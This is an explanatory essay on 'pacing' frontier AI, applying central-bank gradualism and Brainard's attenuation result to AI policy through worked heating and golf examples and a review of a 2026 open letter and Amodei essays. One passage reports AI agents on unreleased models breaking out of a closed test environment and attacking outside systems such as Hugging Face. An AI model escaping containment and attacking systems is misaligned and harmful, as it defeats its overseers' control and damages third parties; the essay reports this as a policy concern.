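# Gradualism under Uncertainty and the Pace of AI Development

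## The proposal to slow AI without stopping it

In the debate over AI, pacing means deliberately slowing the growth in what the most capable models can do without stopping it. Gradualism, an older idea from the economics of policy, holds that a decision-maker who is unsure what a policy will do should sometimes move towards a goal in smaller or slower steps than full knowledge would recommend. Economists have studied gradualism since the 1960s, mostly with central banks in mind. Pacing became a serious proposal in 2026, and its resemblance to gradualism raises the question of whether the economics supports it.

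Frontier AI consists of the most capable models at a given time, including those not yet released to the public. Companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before releasing them, according to Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group. A rule that delayed only public releases could therefore leave frontier development as fast as before.

Much of the worry about speed comes from recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable AI models. Companies have done limited versions of this for years, using models to write code that filters training data or to make the arithmetic on their chips more efficient. In the most extreme version, a model would build its successor, which would build its own successor, with no person intervening in or understanding the process. AI cannot yet do this. If it could, each improvement might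 shorten the wait for the next, and progress would accelerate. Fist and Khan write that a shortage of computing power, a shortage of data, or diminishing returns on research as the easy discoveries run out could prevent this.

There are three broad positions on the pace of AI development. Full speed means that developers advance as fast as money, hardware and competition allow. A halt, or pause, means that frontier capabilities stop growing for a set time or until some condition is met. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an international agreement for a halt. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research until development could continue safely. People could keep using the safe AI applications they already have.

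Pacing lies between the two, and its supporters define it differently. In August 2026, the blogger thezvi collected some of their definitions in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compared a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to declining to bolt a rocket engine onto the car. Dean Ball, who signed that summer's open letter on pacing, meant a temporary slowdown relative to a forecast, to a rate still much faster than the present one. Someone who doubts the forecast will think there is little to slow down, and thezvi argues that much of the disagreement over pacing is about how fast AI would progress if left alone. Fist and Khan propose a more targeted version, which would move talent and computing power away from the riskiest kinds of automated AI research and towards safety work and the spread of existing AI through the economy. Their scheme need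 not slow innovation as a whole.

### The debate in 2026

On 28 July 2026 employees of the frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early version had 1,171 signatures, and the programmer and blogger Willison reported 1,324 soon afterwards. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The letter says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It adds that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Its only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing.

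That is a request for the means to slow AI development, which someone can support without wanting to slow it yet. Some readers missed this distinction. In a letter that thezvi reproduces, Senator Bernie Sanders described the employees as calling for "a pause button" and told three chief executives to pause development immediately.

One signatory, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further than the letter in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should slow the rate at which they improve their models, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that in July a group of AI agents running on unreleased OpenAI models had broken out of a closed test environment and attacked outside systems, including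 those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that a more capable group with equally bad aims could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within a year.

His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

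Amodei also said he had seen little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. Extra time would therefore have helped very little. He thinks this has changed, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment (the work of making AI models behave as people intend). The whole case for slowing down depends on this empirical claim, which could turn out to be false.

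In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to doubt that AI could be built safely. He still wanted a slower pace, and he outlined legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks.

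The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, replied the next day. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed the essay but disagreed with the order of its steps. The group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume development only if that failed and China's leadership seemed set on racing regardless, and would then go as slowly as it could without losing.

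The two sides are closer than "pace" and "pause" suggest, since the AI Futures Project also expects a long period of slow progress if its negotiations succeed. They disagree most about how much time is needed for safety. Amodei thinks a year or two could help a lot, while Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and therefore requires a deal.

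Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that an unrestrained race invites the worst outcomes, but objected to letting the industry police itself and pointed out that Amodei's own company was winning the race. thezvi sorts the full-speed side's objections to a pause into three kinds: nobody can coordinate one, the benefits forgone are too large, and AI will not become powerful enough to need one. All three also apply to pacing, though less strongly. President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and Congress has passed little, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, though Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Amodei notes, however, that the White House's voluntary accord with the industry advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators.

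### Acting when the effects are unknown

Nobody has good estimates of how much a given government restriction would slow AI, or of how much safer the extra months would make people. Economists have long studied the general problem of how far a decision-maker should act when the effects of acting are unknown.

The argument uses three terms, which a heated flat can illustrate. A tenant sets the radiator valve in the morning and comes home in the evening. The valve setting is the *instrument*, the quantity she controls directly. The temperature she wants when she returns, say 20°C, is the *target*. A *loss function* assigns a number to how bad each miss is. The usual choice is the square of the miss, so four degrees off is four times as bad as two degrees off, and too hot is as bad as too cold. On an average day the unheated flat would reach 12°C, and each notch on the valve adds two degrees,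 so she should choose four notches.

She could be uncertain in three ways. She may not know what the weather will do, which is an unknown shock because it pushes the temperature up or down whatever she does with the valve. If she has just moved in, she may not know whether a notch adds one degree or three. This is parameter uncertainty, because she understands how the flat works but is missing a number. Or she may misunderstand how the flat works, because the landlord has installed a hidden thermostat that works against her, or because the valve heats the flat next door. This is model uncertainty, and she may have no sensible way of assigning probabilities to the possibilities. Pill (2026), the Bank of England's chief economist, uses the former governor Mervyn King's phrase "radical uncertainty" for cases where probabilities can't sensibly be assigned.

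The oldest result in the field concerns the weather. Suppose it is equally likely to add three degrees or take three away. If the tenant chooses *x* notches, her expected loss is

(12 + 2*x* − 20)² + 9.

The first term is the square of her average miss. The second is the variance of the weather, which does not depend on *x*, so she cannot reduce it by adjusting the valve. Her expected loss is 9 at four notches and 13 at three or five. If the weather's swings double to six degrees either way, these losses rise to 36 and 40, but four notches is still the best setting.

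Economists call this *certainty equivalence*, meaning that the best action is the one she would take if her average forecast were sure to come true. Herbert Simon and Henri Theil established it in the 1950s. *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning* (Theil 1957) dealt with the harder case of several periods, where the decision-maker chooses a rule for responding to what she learns along the way. Hansen and Sargent, in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*, describe a convenient recipe that follows from this, working out the best plan for someone who can see the future and then replacing the future values with forecasts. The best action still depends on the forecast, but not on the spread around it. If the tenant hears that the day will be four degrees colder than average, she should add two notches.

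The result holds only under its assumptions. If the pipes burst when the flat gets too cold, being too cold does more harm than being too warm, and more variable weather becomes a reason to turn the heating up. If the tenant does not know how much a notch changes the temperature, each notch she turns makes her less certain how warm the evening will be, which can be a reason to take smaller steps. According to *Uncertainty and Simple Monetary Policy Rules*, a Bank of England working paper, economists were at first fairly confident that statistical work could identify the right model of the economy and leave only the shocks unknown. That confidence has not lasted, but the case without uncertainty still serves as a starting point. In a speech for the Federal Reserve (2024), Philip Jefferson described the method that the economist William Brainard introduced in 1967, which is to compute the best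 policy for a world without uncertainty and then adjust it for the particular uncertainty at hand. Even central banks, which can learn from long records of their own decisions, treat the results with care. Haberis, Harrison and colleagues (2025), in *Monetary policymaking under uncertainty*, accept that the theory offers insights but is too simplified to apply directly.

Applying this to AI is an inference, and a looser one than for interest rates. The instrument might be a cap on the computing power that companies use for research, or a required delay before a new AI model may help to build the next. An unexpected breakthrough is a shock. Parameter uncertainty is not knowing how much a given cap would slow progress. Whether automated research leads to runaway acceleration is a question about which model of AI progress is right. There is no agreed target, since nobody has shown what the ideal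 rate of progress would be.

Even so, certainty equivalence is a useful check on the common argument that AI should be slowed because its future is so unpredictable. If the unpredictability is all of the weather kind, and errors in either direction are equally bad, it is no reason to slow down or speed up. An argument from uncertainty for pacing AI has to rest on something else, such as ignorance of what the instrument does, the chance of having the wrong model, or losses that are much worse on one side. The last plainly applies to AI if extinction is a possible outcome, but a loss that lopsided might justify a halt just as well as a slower pace.

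### What a case for pacing has to show

Pacing frontier AI progress is the best policy only if some intermediate rate does better than both a halt and full speed. Many arguments in the debate address only one of these extremes. The risk that AI could help someone start a pandemic counts against proceeding slowly as well as at full speed, and the possibility that AI could cure most major diseases counts against delaying the cures as well as against a halt. Amodei makes both kinds of argument, but together they do not show that an intermediate pace is best, because it might bring most of the danger and postpone most of the benefit.

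If the first small increase in speed from zero brings more benefit than harm, stopping AI development is not the best choice. If the last small increase before full speed brings more harm than benefit, full speed is not the best choice either. If both conditions hold, and small changes in pace have only small effects, some pace in between must be best.

The two comparisons cannot both hold if benefit and harm each grow in proportion to speed. One would then outweigh the other at every speed, and the best policy would be either to stop or to go as fast as possible. A case for pacing therefore needs a reason why each increase in speed does more harm, or less good, than the last. One possible reason, which Amodei gives, is that risk prevention takes time, so it can keep up with moderate progress but falls behind fast progress. Lifland's reply can be read as doubting that slow progress is better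 than none. If nobody yet knows how to make superintelligent AI safe, and finding out will take many years, even slow progress towards it could do more harm than good in the meantime.

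## Why uncertain effects argue for smaller steps

William Brainard's *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (1967) gives one reason why each extra unit of speed might do more harm, or less good, than the last. Brainard studied a decision-maker who does not know how strongly the economy will respond to a policy, and found that the best choice differs significantly from what it would be under certainty. In the simplest version of the problem, the decision-maker should do the same thing on a smaller scale, which economists call *attenuation*.

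### Brainard's calculation

Suppose the tenant with the radiator valve moves to a colder flat. Without heating, the flat would reach 10°C on an average day, and she still wants 20°C, so the gap *g* is ten degrees. She turns the valve *u* notches, each notch adds *b* degrees, and the weather adds a shock *e* that averages zero. Her loss is the square of the difference between the actual temperature and 20°C, or (*bu* + *e* − *g*)².

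If she knew that a notch added exactly one degree, she would choose ten notches. But she has only just moved in. All she knows about *b* is its average, *m*, and its standard deviation, *s*, which measures how far it typically falls from that average. Assume for now that the strength of the heating has nothing to do with the weather. The expected value of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, so her expected loss is

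(*mu* − *g*)² + *s*²*u*² + the variance of *e*.

The first and last terms are familiar from the old flat, and the middle one is new. It comes from not knowing what a notch does, and it is zero if she leaves the valve alone and grows with the square of the number of notches she turns. Williams (2013), in *A Defense of Moderation in Monetary Policy*, gives the same explanation for central banks, that the error in the estimated effect is multiplied by the size of the action, so larger actions bring larger mistakes.

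At the best setting, a tiny turn in either direction makes no difference to the expected loss. Setting the slope to zero gives 2*m*(*mu* − *g*) + 2*s*²*u* = 0, and therefore

*u* = *mg* / (*m*² + *s*²).

With a gap of ten and an average effect of one degree per notch, this comes to 10 / (1 + *s*²). The table leaves out the weather, which adds the same amount everywhere.

| Standard deviation of *b* | Best number of notches | Expected loss at the best setting | Expected loss at ten notches |
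|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 20 | 25 |
| 1 | 5 | 50 | 100 |
| 3 | 1 | 90 | 900 |

Suppose that a notch is equally likely to add half a degree or one and a half, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5. Ten notches would warm the flat by five degrees or fifteen, a miss of five either way, so the average squared miss is 25. Eight notches would warm it by four degrees or twelve, missing by six or two, and the average squared miss falls to 20. She therefore does better with eight notches, even though they leave the flat two degrees too cold on average. A neighbour who saw only her average forecast might think she had miscalculated, and Williams warns against judging central banks in this way.

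With a standard deviation of 3, a notch might add four degrees or take away two, so she cannot be sure that turning the valve will raise the temperature. Turning it the full ten notches would be nine times as bad as leaving it alone, which gives a loss of 100, but she should still turn it one notch.

She never stops at zero because the benefit of a small step is proportional to its size, while the error added by uncertainty about its effect is proportional to the square of its size. In the table's last row, the first tenth of a notch lowers the squared average miss from 100 to about 98 and adds only 0.09 for uncertainty. The last tenth of a notch before ten lowers the squared average miss by only 0.01 and adds almost 18 for uncertainty, so the best setting lies somewhere in between. This is the formal basis for the idea that uncertainty can justify going slower without stopping.

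It requires the average effect to be in the right direction. If *m* is zero, the best step is zero, and if *m* is negative, she should turn the valve the other way. Otherwise, how much she should shrink the step depends only on how *m* compares with *s*. Williams concludes that uncertainty "does not imply inaction". He calculates that the best response is half its full size when *m* equals *s*, and 80 per cent of it when *m* is twice *s*.

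### When the heating depends on the weather

The calculation changes if the strength of the heating is related to the weather. The expected loss then gains a term, 2*u* times the covariance of *b* and *e*, a number that is positive if the two tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. The best step becomes

*u* = (*mg* − covariance) / (*m*² + *s*²).

Suppose the weather adds or subtracts six degrees, and a notch adds one and a half degrees on cold days but only half a degree on warm ones. The covariance between the weather and the effect of a notch is −3, and the best setting is 10.4 notches, slightly more than she would choose if she knew that every notch added one degree. In this case, turning up the heating evens out the effect of the weather, because each notch adds more heat on cold days.

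If the heating is instead strong on warm days and weak on cold ones, the covariance is +3 and she should turn the valve only 5.6 notches. If the weather swung by more than twenty degrees either way, the best number of notches would be negative, so she would have to cool a flat that is on average too cold. Such a climate is unrealistic, but it shows that uncertainty about an instrument does not always call for a smaller step in the same direction. The best step depends on whether the instrument is strongest when it is most needed.

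### What central banks did with the result

Alan Blinder, vice chair of the Federal Reserve in the mid-1990s, turned Brainard's result into the rule of thumb that policymakers should work out the best policy while ignoring uncertainty "and then do less". *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, quotes this advice along with Blinder's admission that the principle, though "extremely wise", is not robust. The paper found that uncertainty about how long shocks last can call for more action. Blinder nevertheless kept the principle in mind at the Federal Reserve. Jefferson's *Economic Uncertainty and the Evolution of Monetary Policymaking* (2024) quotes him as writing in 1998 that "a little stodginess at the central bank is entirely appropriate".

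Jefferson sees the same logic in how Alan Greenspan ran the Federal Reserve in the late 1990s. Unemployment had fallen below the level that many analysts thought the economy could sustain without rising inflation, which would normally be a reason to raise interest rates. Greenspan suspected that new technology had changed the economy, and he persuaded his colleagues to wait one more meeting. Between 1996 and 1998 they raised rates only once, inflation fell from above 2 per cent to below it, and the economy added 9.3 million jobs. This is only one case, so it is weak evidence that the method works. Waiting also gave the Fed new data at each meeting, a benefit that Brainard's calculation leaves out.

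The fullest defence of small steps by a central banker is *Gradualism* (Bernanke, 2004), a speech by Ben Bernanke, then a governor of the Federal Reserve and later its chair. Between June 1989 and September 1992 the Fed cut its main interest rate by 6.75 percentage points in 24 moves, 21 of them a quarter of a point. Bernanke asked why the Fed did not move the rate straight to the level it wanted, which he called the "cold turkey" approach. He compared the Fed to a golfer who is leading a miniature golf tournament at the last hole but has to use an unfamiliar putter. Only a disastrous shot would lose the tournament, so the golfer should hit the ball more softly than usual and approach the hole in several short putts.

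Unlike the tenant, who sets the valve once and on average ends up short of her target, the golfer takes several strokes and eventually reaches the hole. If he applied Brainard's formula to each stroke, and a stroke's average effect were twice its standard deviation, he would on average cover four-fifths of the remaining distance each time. When actions can be repeated, attenuation therefore means approaching the same target more slowly. This is gradualism, and it is what most supporters of pacing have in mind.

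Bernanke had other reasons for gradual changes. Economic data are noisy, so a strong reaction to this month's figures may be a reaction to an error. Small steps let policymakers see what their actions do before they take more. A central bank that usually follows one rise with another can also move mortgage and bond rates with a small change, because investors expect more to follow. Slower changes also give banks, households and businesses time to adjust.

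Some of these reasons carry over to AI more easily than others. Capability measurements are also noisy, and institutions need time to adjust to new technology, just as banks do to new interest rates. They would need this time even if everybody knew exactly what AI was going to do, so this argument for pacing is independent of Brainard's. The argument about mortgage rates depends on how bond markets work and has no obvious counterpart in AI.

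Economists dispute how far the Fed followed Brainard. Glenn Rudebusch argued that interest rates move slowly because the economy does, and that the Fed responds to it fairly promptly. Bernanke replied that later studies had generally needed both this explanation and gradual adjustment by the Fed to fit the record. He also conceded that there is no general rule about how uncertainty should affect the speed of policy. In his example, a golfer putting to a hole on a raised plateau should hit harder, because a putt that is too soft rolls back out of bounds. But he claimed that gradual policy normally did better in simulations of realistic economies. Those simulations are not evidence about AI, for which no comparable models exist.

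### Which instrument is uncertain?

Nobody appears to have published work applying Brainard's formula to the pace of AI, so any such application is an inference. The main difficulty is deciding what the instrument is, because two natural choices lead to opposite advice.

Suppose first that the instrument is capability growth itself. A decision-maker chooses how many units of growth to allow in a year, and each unit changes the world by an uncertain amount. She wants ten units of change, because less would forgo useful technology and more would exceed people's ability to cope. If a unit of growth brings one unit of change on average, with a standard deviation of one, she should choose five units of growth rather than ten, which means slowing growth without stopping it.

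Now suppose the instrument is regulation. Without it, capabilities would grow by twenty units, and the government would prefer ten. Each unit of restriction removes one unit of growth on average, again with a standard deviation of one. The gap is ten, as before, and the best amount of restriction is five. Growth then averages fifteen units. The same formula gives growth of five in the first case and fifteen in this one, the first below and the second above the ten that would be best if all the effects were known.

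The precedent from economics mostly supports the version of the argument about regulation. Central bankers apply Brainard's result to their own interventions. Williams used it to defend the Federal Reserve against critics who wanted it to do more about high unemployment after the financial crisis. *Macroprudential policy under uncertainty* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, applies a similar set-up to financial regulation. Its regulator is unsure how capital requirements, the rules on how far banks must fund themselves with their shareholders' money, will affect financial stability. The regulator wants to avoid both an unstable system and "the stability of the graveyard", in which banks are safe because little economic activity takes place. Brainard's algebra implies that this regulator should hold back somewhat, and an opponent of AI regulation could make the same argument.

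The two versions disagree because the formula pulls the answer towards zero, which means a halt when the instrument is growth and unrestricted growth when it is regulation. Brainard's model assumes that leaving the instrument at zero adds no uncertainty of its own, so whichever option counts as zero becomes the one with the best-understood consequences. The assumption is not quite right for either option. A halt has uncertain effects, since some developers might cheat and people would go on finding new uses for existing models. But the assumption is much less accurate for unrestricted growth, because a government that leaves AI companies alone still does not know what their products will do.

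In practice, a government is uncertain both about how its restrictions affect growth and about how growth affects the world. A small extension of Brainard's model, which is again an inference, covers both. If the two uncertainties are independent, the problem splits into two stages. The government first uses the formula to decide how much growth it wants, which in the example is five units. It then applies the formula to the fifteen-unit gap between twenty and five to decide how much to restrict growth. The best restriction is 15 / (1 + *s*²), where *s* is the standard deviation of the effect of one unit of restriction.

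If *s* is 0.5, the best choice is twelve units of restriction, and growth averages eight units, slower than the ten that would be best under full knowledge. If *s* is 1, the best choice is 7.5 units of restriction, and growth averages 12.5, which is faster than under full knowledge. The change from slower to faster comes when *s* is about 0.7. Uncertainty about AI is therefore a reason for more restriction, while uncertainty about regulation is a reason for less, and the balance depends on their relative size. Someone who thinks the effects of advanced AI range from curing most diseases to extinction, and that a given rule would slow progress by one to three months, should favour stronger restrictions than full knowledge would recommend. Someone who thinks the rule could just as easily do nothing as drive development into secrecy should be more hesitant.

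The version that treats growth as the instrument best fits a single company. When Anthropic delayed a training run by at least six weeks, it set the pace of its own work fairly directly, though not the pace of the whole frontier.

Governments can also reduce their uncertainty by choosing their instruments well. In Williams's model, a central bank can change interest rates or buy bonds, but bond purchases work through the same channel with added uncertainty. The bank should therefore rely on interest rates until they reach zero, and only then buy bonds. Brainard found that a decision-maker should generally use every available instrument, even for a single target. The two findings are compatible because using several instruments helps when their errors are at least partly independent and tend to cancel. With one instrument that has an average effect of one and a standard deviation of one, the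 tenant would close half her gap on average and have an expected loss of 50. With two such instruments that are independent, she would close two-thirds of the gap on average and reduce her expected loss to 33. Combining several measures to slow AI could have the same advantage if they would fail for different reasons.

The covariance between a policy's effect and the speed of progress also matters here. A waiting period is a required delay before developers may use a new frontier model to build its successors. Such a delay will hardly slow progress if AI turns out to be of little use in AI research, but will slow it a lot if AI research is speeding itself up. The delay would therefore have the most effect when progress is fastest, which is a reason to make it longer than the simple formula suggests. A cap on research computing power might instead have the least effect when progress is fastest,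 if that progress came from ideas that need little computing power. Nobody has measured either relationship, but the sign of the covariance could matter more than the size of the uncertainty.

### The target and the loss

The Federal Reserve aims for 2 per cent inflation, and everyone can see when it misses. Nobody has agreed on a similar target for AI. One candidate is the fastest growth that safety research can keep up with, and another is the amount of change that labour markets and governments can absorb in a year. These rates could be very different, and nobody has quantified either.

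Not knowing the ideal amount of change is not by itself a reason to go slower. If that amount is unrelated to how strongly each unit of growth affects the world, only its expected value matters when choosing a growth rate. But if the futures in which AI changes the world most per unit of growth are also the ones in which people can cope with the least change, the covariance between the two is negative and the best growth rate falls further.

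Squared loss is a more serious problem. It suits interest rates fairly well, because too much inflation and too little are both bad and a central bank can usually correct either one later. With AI, people could make up for some of the harm of going too slowly by speeding up later, although not for the deaths of patients whom an earlier cure would have saved. Going too fast may be harder to correct, because AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe and new capabilities are hard to take back once many people have them.

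In the reverse of Bernanke's plateau example, the danger lies beyond the hole. Suppose the hole is ten metres away, and the ball is equally likely to travel half as far as the golfer intends or one and a half times as far. Brainard's formula tells him to aim for eight metres. If there is a pond eleven metres away, he should aim for about 7.3 metres instead, so that even the longer shot stops at the water's edge. Irreversible harm at a known distance is therefore a reason for the golfer to play somewhat more cautiously, but not to stop playing.

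If, as far as the golfer knows, the water could start anywhere in front of him, the argument against stopping weakens. In Brainard's model, a small first step was always worth taking because its risk grew only with the square of its size. But the chance of reaching a pond that could be anywhere grows in proportion to the length of the stroke, as the benefit does. If losing the ball would be bad enough, the golfer should leave it where it is.

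## When uncertainty calls for stronger action

A doctor who is unsure how potent a medicine is should start with a smaller dose. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, used this comparison to explain Brainard's result in *Monetary Policy in a Changing Economy* (Powell, 2018), a speech defending gradual rises in interest rates. But he also described two cases in which doing too little does more harm than doing too much. One is when a central bank is trying to prevent something severe, such as a financial crisis. The other is when people stop trusting that inflation will return to its target. In a crisis, he said, "We will do whatever it takes" is likely to work better than a promise of cautious steps toward doing so.

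Brainard himself found one exception, which depends on the covariance between an instrument's effect and the shocks it has to offset. Later economists found others that do not need this covariance. They derived these results for interest rates, so every application to AI is an inference, and each result has conditions that may not hold for AI.

### When the problem may feed on itself

The tenant in Brainard's problem knew how cold her flat was but not what the valve did. A central bank could face the opposite problem, knowing exactly how its interest rate affects inflation but not how much of this year's inflation will carry over into the next.

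Write *y* for the gap between inflation and its target, and *u* for the change in inflation that the bank brings about. In the first year

*y*₁ = *a*·*y*₀ + *u*₁,

and the same law links the second year to the first. The number *a* is the persistence of inflation. If it is 0, the gap disappears by itself. If it is 1, the gap carries over in full, and if it is 2, the gap doubles. The bank knows that *a* averages 1 and has variance *v*. Each year brings a new value of *a*, independent of the last, and the bank has to act before it learns the value. Pushing inflation down also has costs, such as lost jobs, so the bank minimises the expected value of *y*₁² + *u*₁² + *y*₂² + *u*₂².

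It is easiest to start with the second year, when the expected loss still to come is

(*y*₁ + *u*₂)² + *v*·*y*₁² + *u*₂².

The middle term comes from not knowing *a*, and the bank cannot change it when choosing *u*₂ because *y*₁ is already fixed. The best choice is *u*₂ = −*y*₁/2 for any *v*, which leaves an expected loss of (½ + *v*)·*y*₁².

In the first year, however, the bank can still influence *y*₁. It minimises

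(3/2 + *v*)·[(*y*₀ + *u*₁)² + *v*·*y*₀²] + *u*₁²,

which gives

*u*₁ = −*y*₀·(3/2 + *v*) / (5/2 + *v*).

The bank offsets 0.60 of the initial gap if it knows the persistence (*v* = 0), and 0.71 if *v* is 1. With inflation ten points above target, it would push inflation down by 6 points in the first case and 7.1 in the second.

In Brainard's problem, an unknown number multiplies the action, so acting more strongly adds uncertainty. Here an unknown number multiplies whatever inflation remains at the end of the first year, so the bank acts more strongly at the start to leave less inflation and therefore less uncertainty.

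Uncertainty also shifts more of the response to the first step, which is the reverse of gradualism. A bank that knew the persistence would push inflation down by 6 points and then 2. When *v* is 1, the bank pushes it down by 7.1 points and then by 1.4 on average. The gain in this example is modest. The expected loss is 321 with the stronger first step and 326 if the bank sticks to 6 points, because most of the loss comes from first-year uncertainty that the bank cannot influence.

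*Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (2023) traces the result to Craine's *Optimal monetary policy with uncertainty* (1979), which used a model with a single variable to control. Söderström's *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters* (2002) found the same effect in a fuller model of the economy, and also found that uncertainty about the model's other parameters weakens the best response. In the worked example, the effect depends on action having a drawback. If pushing inflation down had no drawback, the bank would remove the whole expected gap at once even with full knowledge, so uncertainty could not make it do more.

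In August 2022, when inflation was surging, Isabel Schnabel, a member of the European Central Bank's executive board, relied on this research in *Monetary policy and the Great Volatility* (Schnabel, 2022). She recommended a path of determination over one of caution, even at the risk of lower growth and higher unemployment. Most central bankers, she said, had underestimated the persistence of inflation for a year and a half. She adopted the economist Carl Walsh's earlier advice that central banks should act as if inflation were persistent, because underestimating its persistence does more harm than overestimating it. Brandao-Marques, Meeks and Nguyen later reached a similar conclusion with an estimated model of the euro area in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Inflation Persistence* (2024). They found that high uncertainty about how wages, profits and prices behave calls for raising interest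 rates earlier.

Recursive self-improvement would make AI progress persistent in much the same way. Let *y* be the gap between what frontier models can do and what people can safely control. If models help to build their successors, this year's gap could multiply into a larger one next year, and nobody knows by how much. A government that took this view would want to brake firmly at first and ease off once the gap had narrowed, rather than brake lightly and tighten a little each year. A firm brake need not be a halt, because methods of control also improve, so capabilities could still grow somewhat while the gap closes.

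The conclusion holds only if the brake's effect is fairly well known. Suppose that each unit of action has an average effect of one and a standard deviation of *s*, independent of *a*. With *v* at 1, the best first response falls from 0.71 of the gap to 0.61 when *s* is 0.5, and to 0.42 when *s* is 1. Once *s* is above about 0.8, the best first response is below 0.60, its value under full knowledge, however uncertain the persistence is. In this model, a government can therefore justify a firmer brake by pointing to runaway progress if its brake is reliable, but not if it has no idea whether its rules would slow AI research.

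The example also assumes that the bank can choose a new action each year. If a government could not easily repeal its restrictions, the harm from restricting too much would also persist, and a strong first step would look less attractive.

### When others expect caution

Central banks, unlike the tenant adjusting a radiator in Brainard's example, deal with people who act on what they expect the bank to do next. Firms that expect high inflation raise their prices now, which causes some of the inflation they expected.

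*A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy* (Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver, 2020) added these expectations to Brainard's model. In the simplest version, inflation depends on the interest rate, a shock, and the inflation the public expected. Suppose a one-point rise in the interest rate lowers inflation by one point on average, with a standard deviation of one. Brainard's formula then halves the bank's response. Now suppose everyone can see a shock coming that will add two points to inflation. The bank plans to offset one point and tolerate the other.

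But the public can predict this. People expect inflation to be one point above target, and firms raise prices accordingly, so the bank faces three points of extra inflation. It offsets half of that and tolerates the other one and a half points. The public expects this too, and the adjustment continues until the bank faces four points. It then raises the interest rate by two points, and inflation is still two points above target. If the public had known that the bank would ignore its doubts, the same two-point rise would have kept inflation on target.

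Dupraz and his co-authors call this the cautiousness bias. It arises because the bank makes each decision afresh and takes the public's expectations as given. It would do better to commit in advance to responding fully to shocks everyone can foresee. It should still respond cautiously to surprises, since people's expectations don't account for them. If the bank cannot make that commitment, society could appoint a central banker who worries less about uncertainty than the public does.

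In a version of the model where people learn about a shock gradually, the bank can be cautious at first but must eventually move as far as it would have without caution. Banque de France's *A pitfall of cautiousness* (2024), a summary for general readers, adds that the model is too stylised to show how harmful following Brainard would be, and that there can be other reasons to move gradually, including financial stability.

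Powell's speech gives a historical reason to take expectations seriously. From about 1965, the Federal Reserve relied on overly optimistic estimates of how far unemployment could fall without raising inflation. It also paid too little attention to people's rising expectations of inflation, and by the early 1980s inflation was in double digits. In 2018, with expectations stable, Powell could defend gradual changes while promising to act forcefully if expectations began to drift.

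Schnabel thought in 2022 that inflation expectations were drifting. The median consumer in the euro area expected inflation of almost 3 per cent three years ahead, compared with 2 per cent during the pandemic. She suggested that people might have concluded that central banks were reacting too slowly. She also warned against pausing at the first sign of improvement, because inflation might be harder to bring down if the public expected the central bank to give up early.

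AI companies also plan around what they expect governments to do. If they expect only light restrictions, they will order more chips, build more data centres and hire more researchers. Capabilities would then grow faster than the government had assumed, and it might eventually have to impose the heavy restrictions it had wanted to avoid. Companies know their own research plans better than any regulator does, so they would foresee many developments that surprised the government, and the case for caution about surprises would apply to fewer developments.

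This problem is less serious when expectations feed back less strongly. In the inflation example, if only half of any expected inflation passes into prices, the bank raises rates by 1.33 points and inflation ends up 1.33 points above target. Caution still backfires somewhat, but the bank does act less. Nobody has measured how strongly expectations feed back into AI investment, which also depends on customers, competitors and the supply of chips.

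Companies that expected a strict limit in a year might hurry to finish large training runs before it took effect, so a slow, well-advertised tightening could speed up development at first. A government would need to consider what its policy leads companies to expect, and a rule fixed in law might work better than a regulator who decides each case cautiously.

### Acting boldly in order to learn

Brainard's tenant treats her ignorance of the valve as permanent. If she is going to live in the flat for years, she has a reason to find out what the valve does, and small turns are a slow way to do so.

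Suppose again that a notch adds one degree on average, with a standard deviation of one, and that the weather moves the temperature by about three degrees in either direction. If she leaves the valve alone, the evening temperature depends only on the weather, and she learns nothing about the valve. If she turns it one notch, the weather will probably hide the effect. If her uncertainty about both is bell-shaped, the standard deviation of her estimate of a notch's effect falls only from 1 to 0.95. A turn of five notches, the setting given by Brainard's formula, lowers it to 0.51, and a turn of ten lowers it to 0.29. If she has many evenings ahead of her, she should turn the valve somewhat more than five notches, accepting a larger expected miss tonight for better control later.

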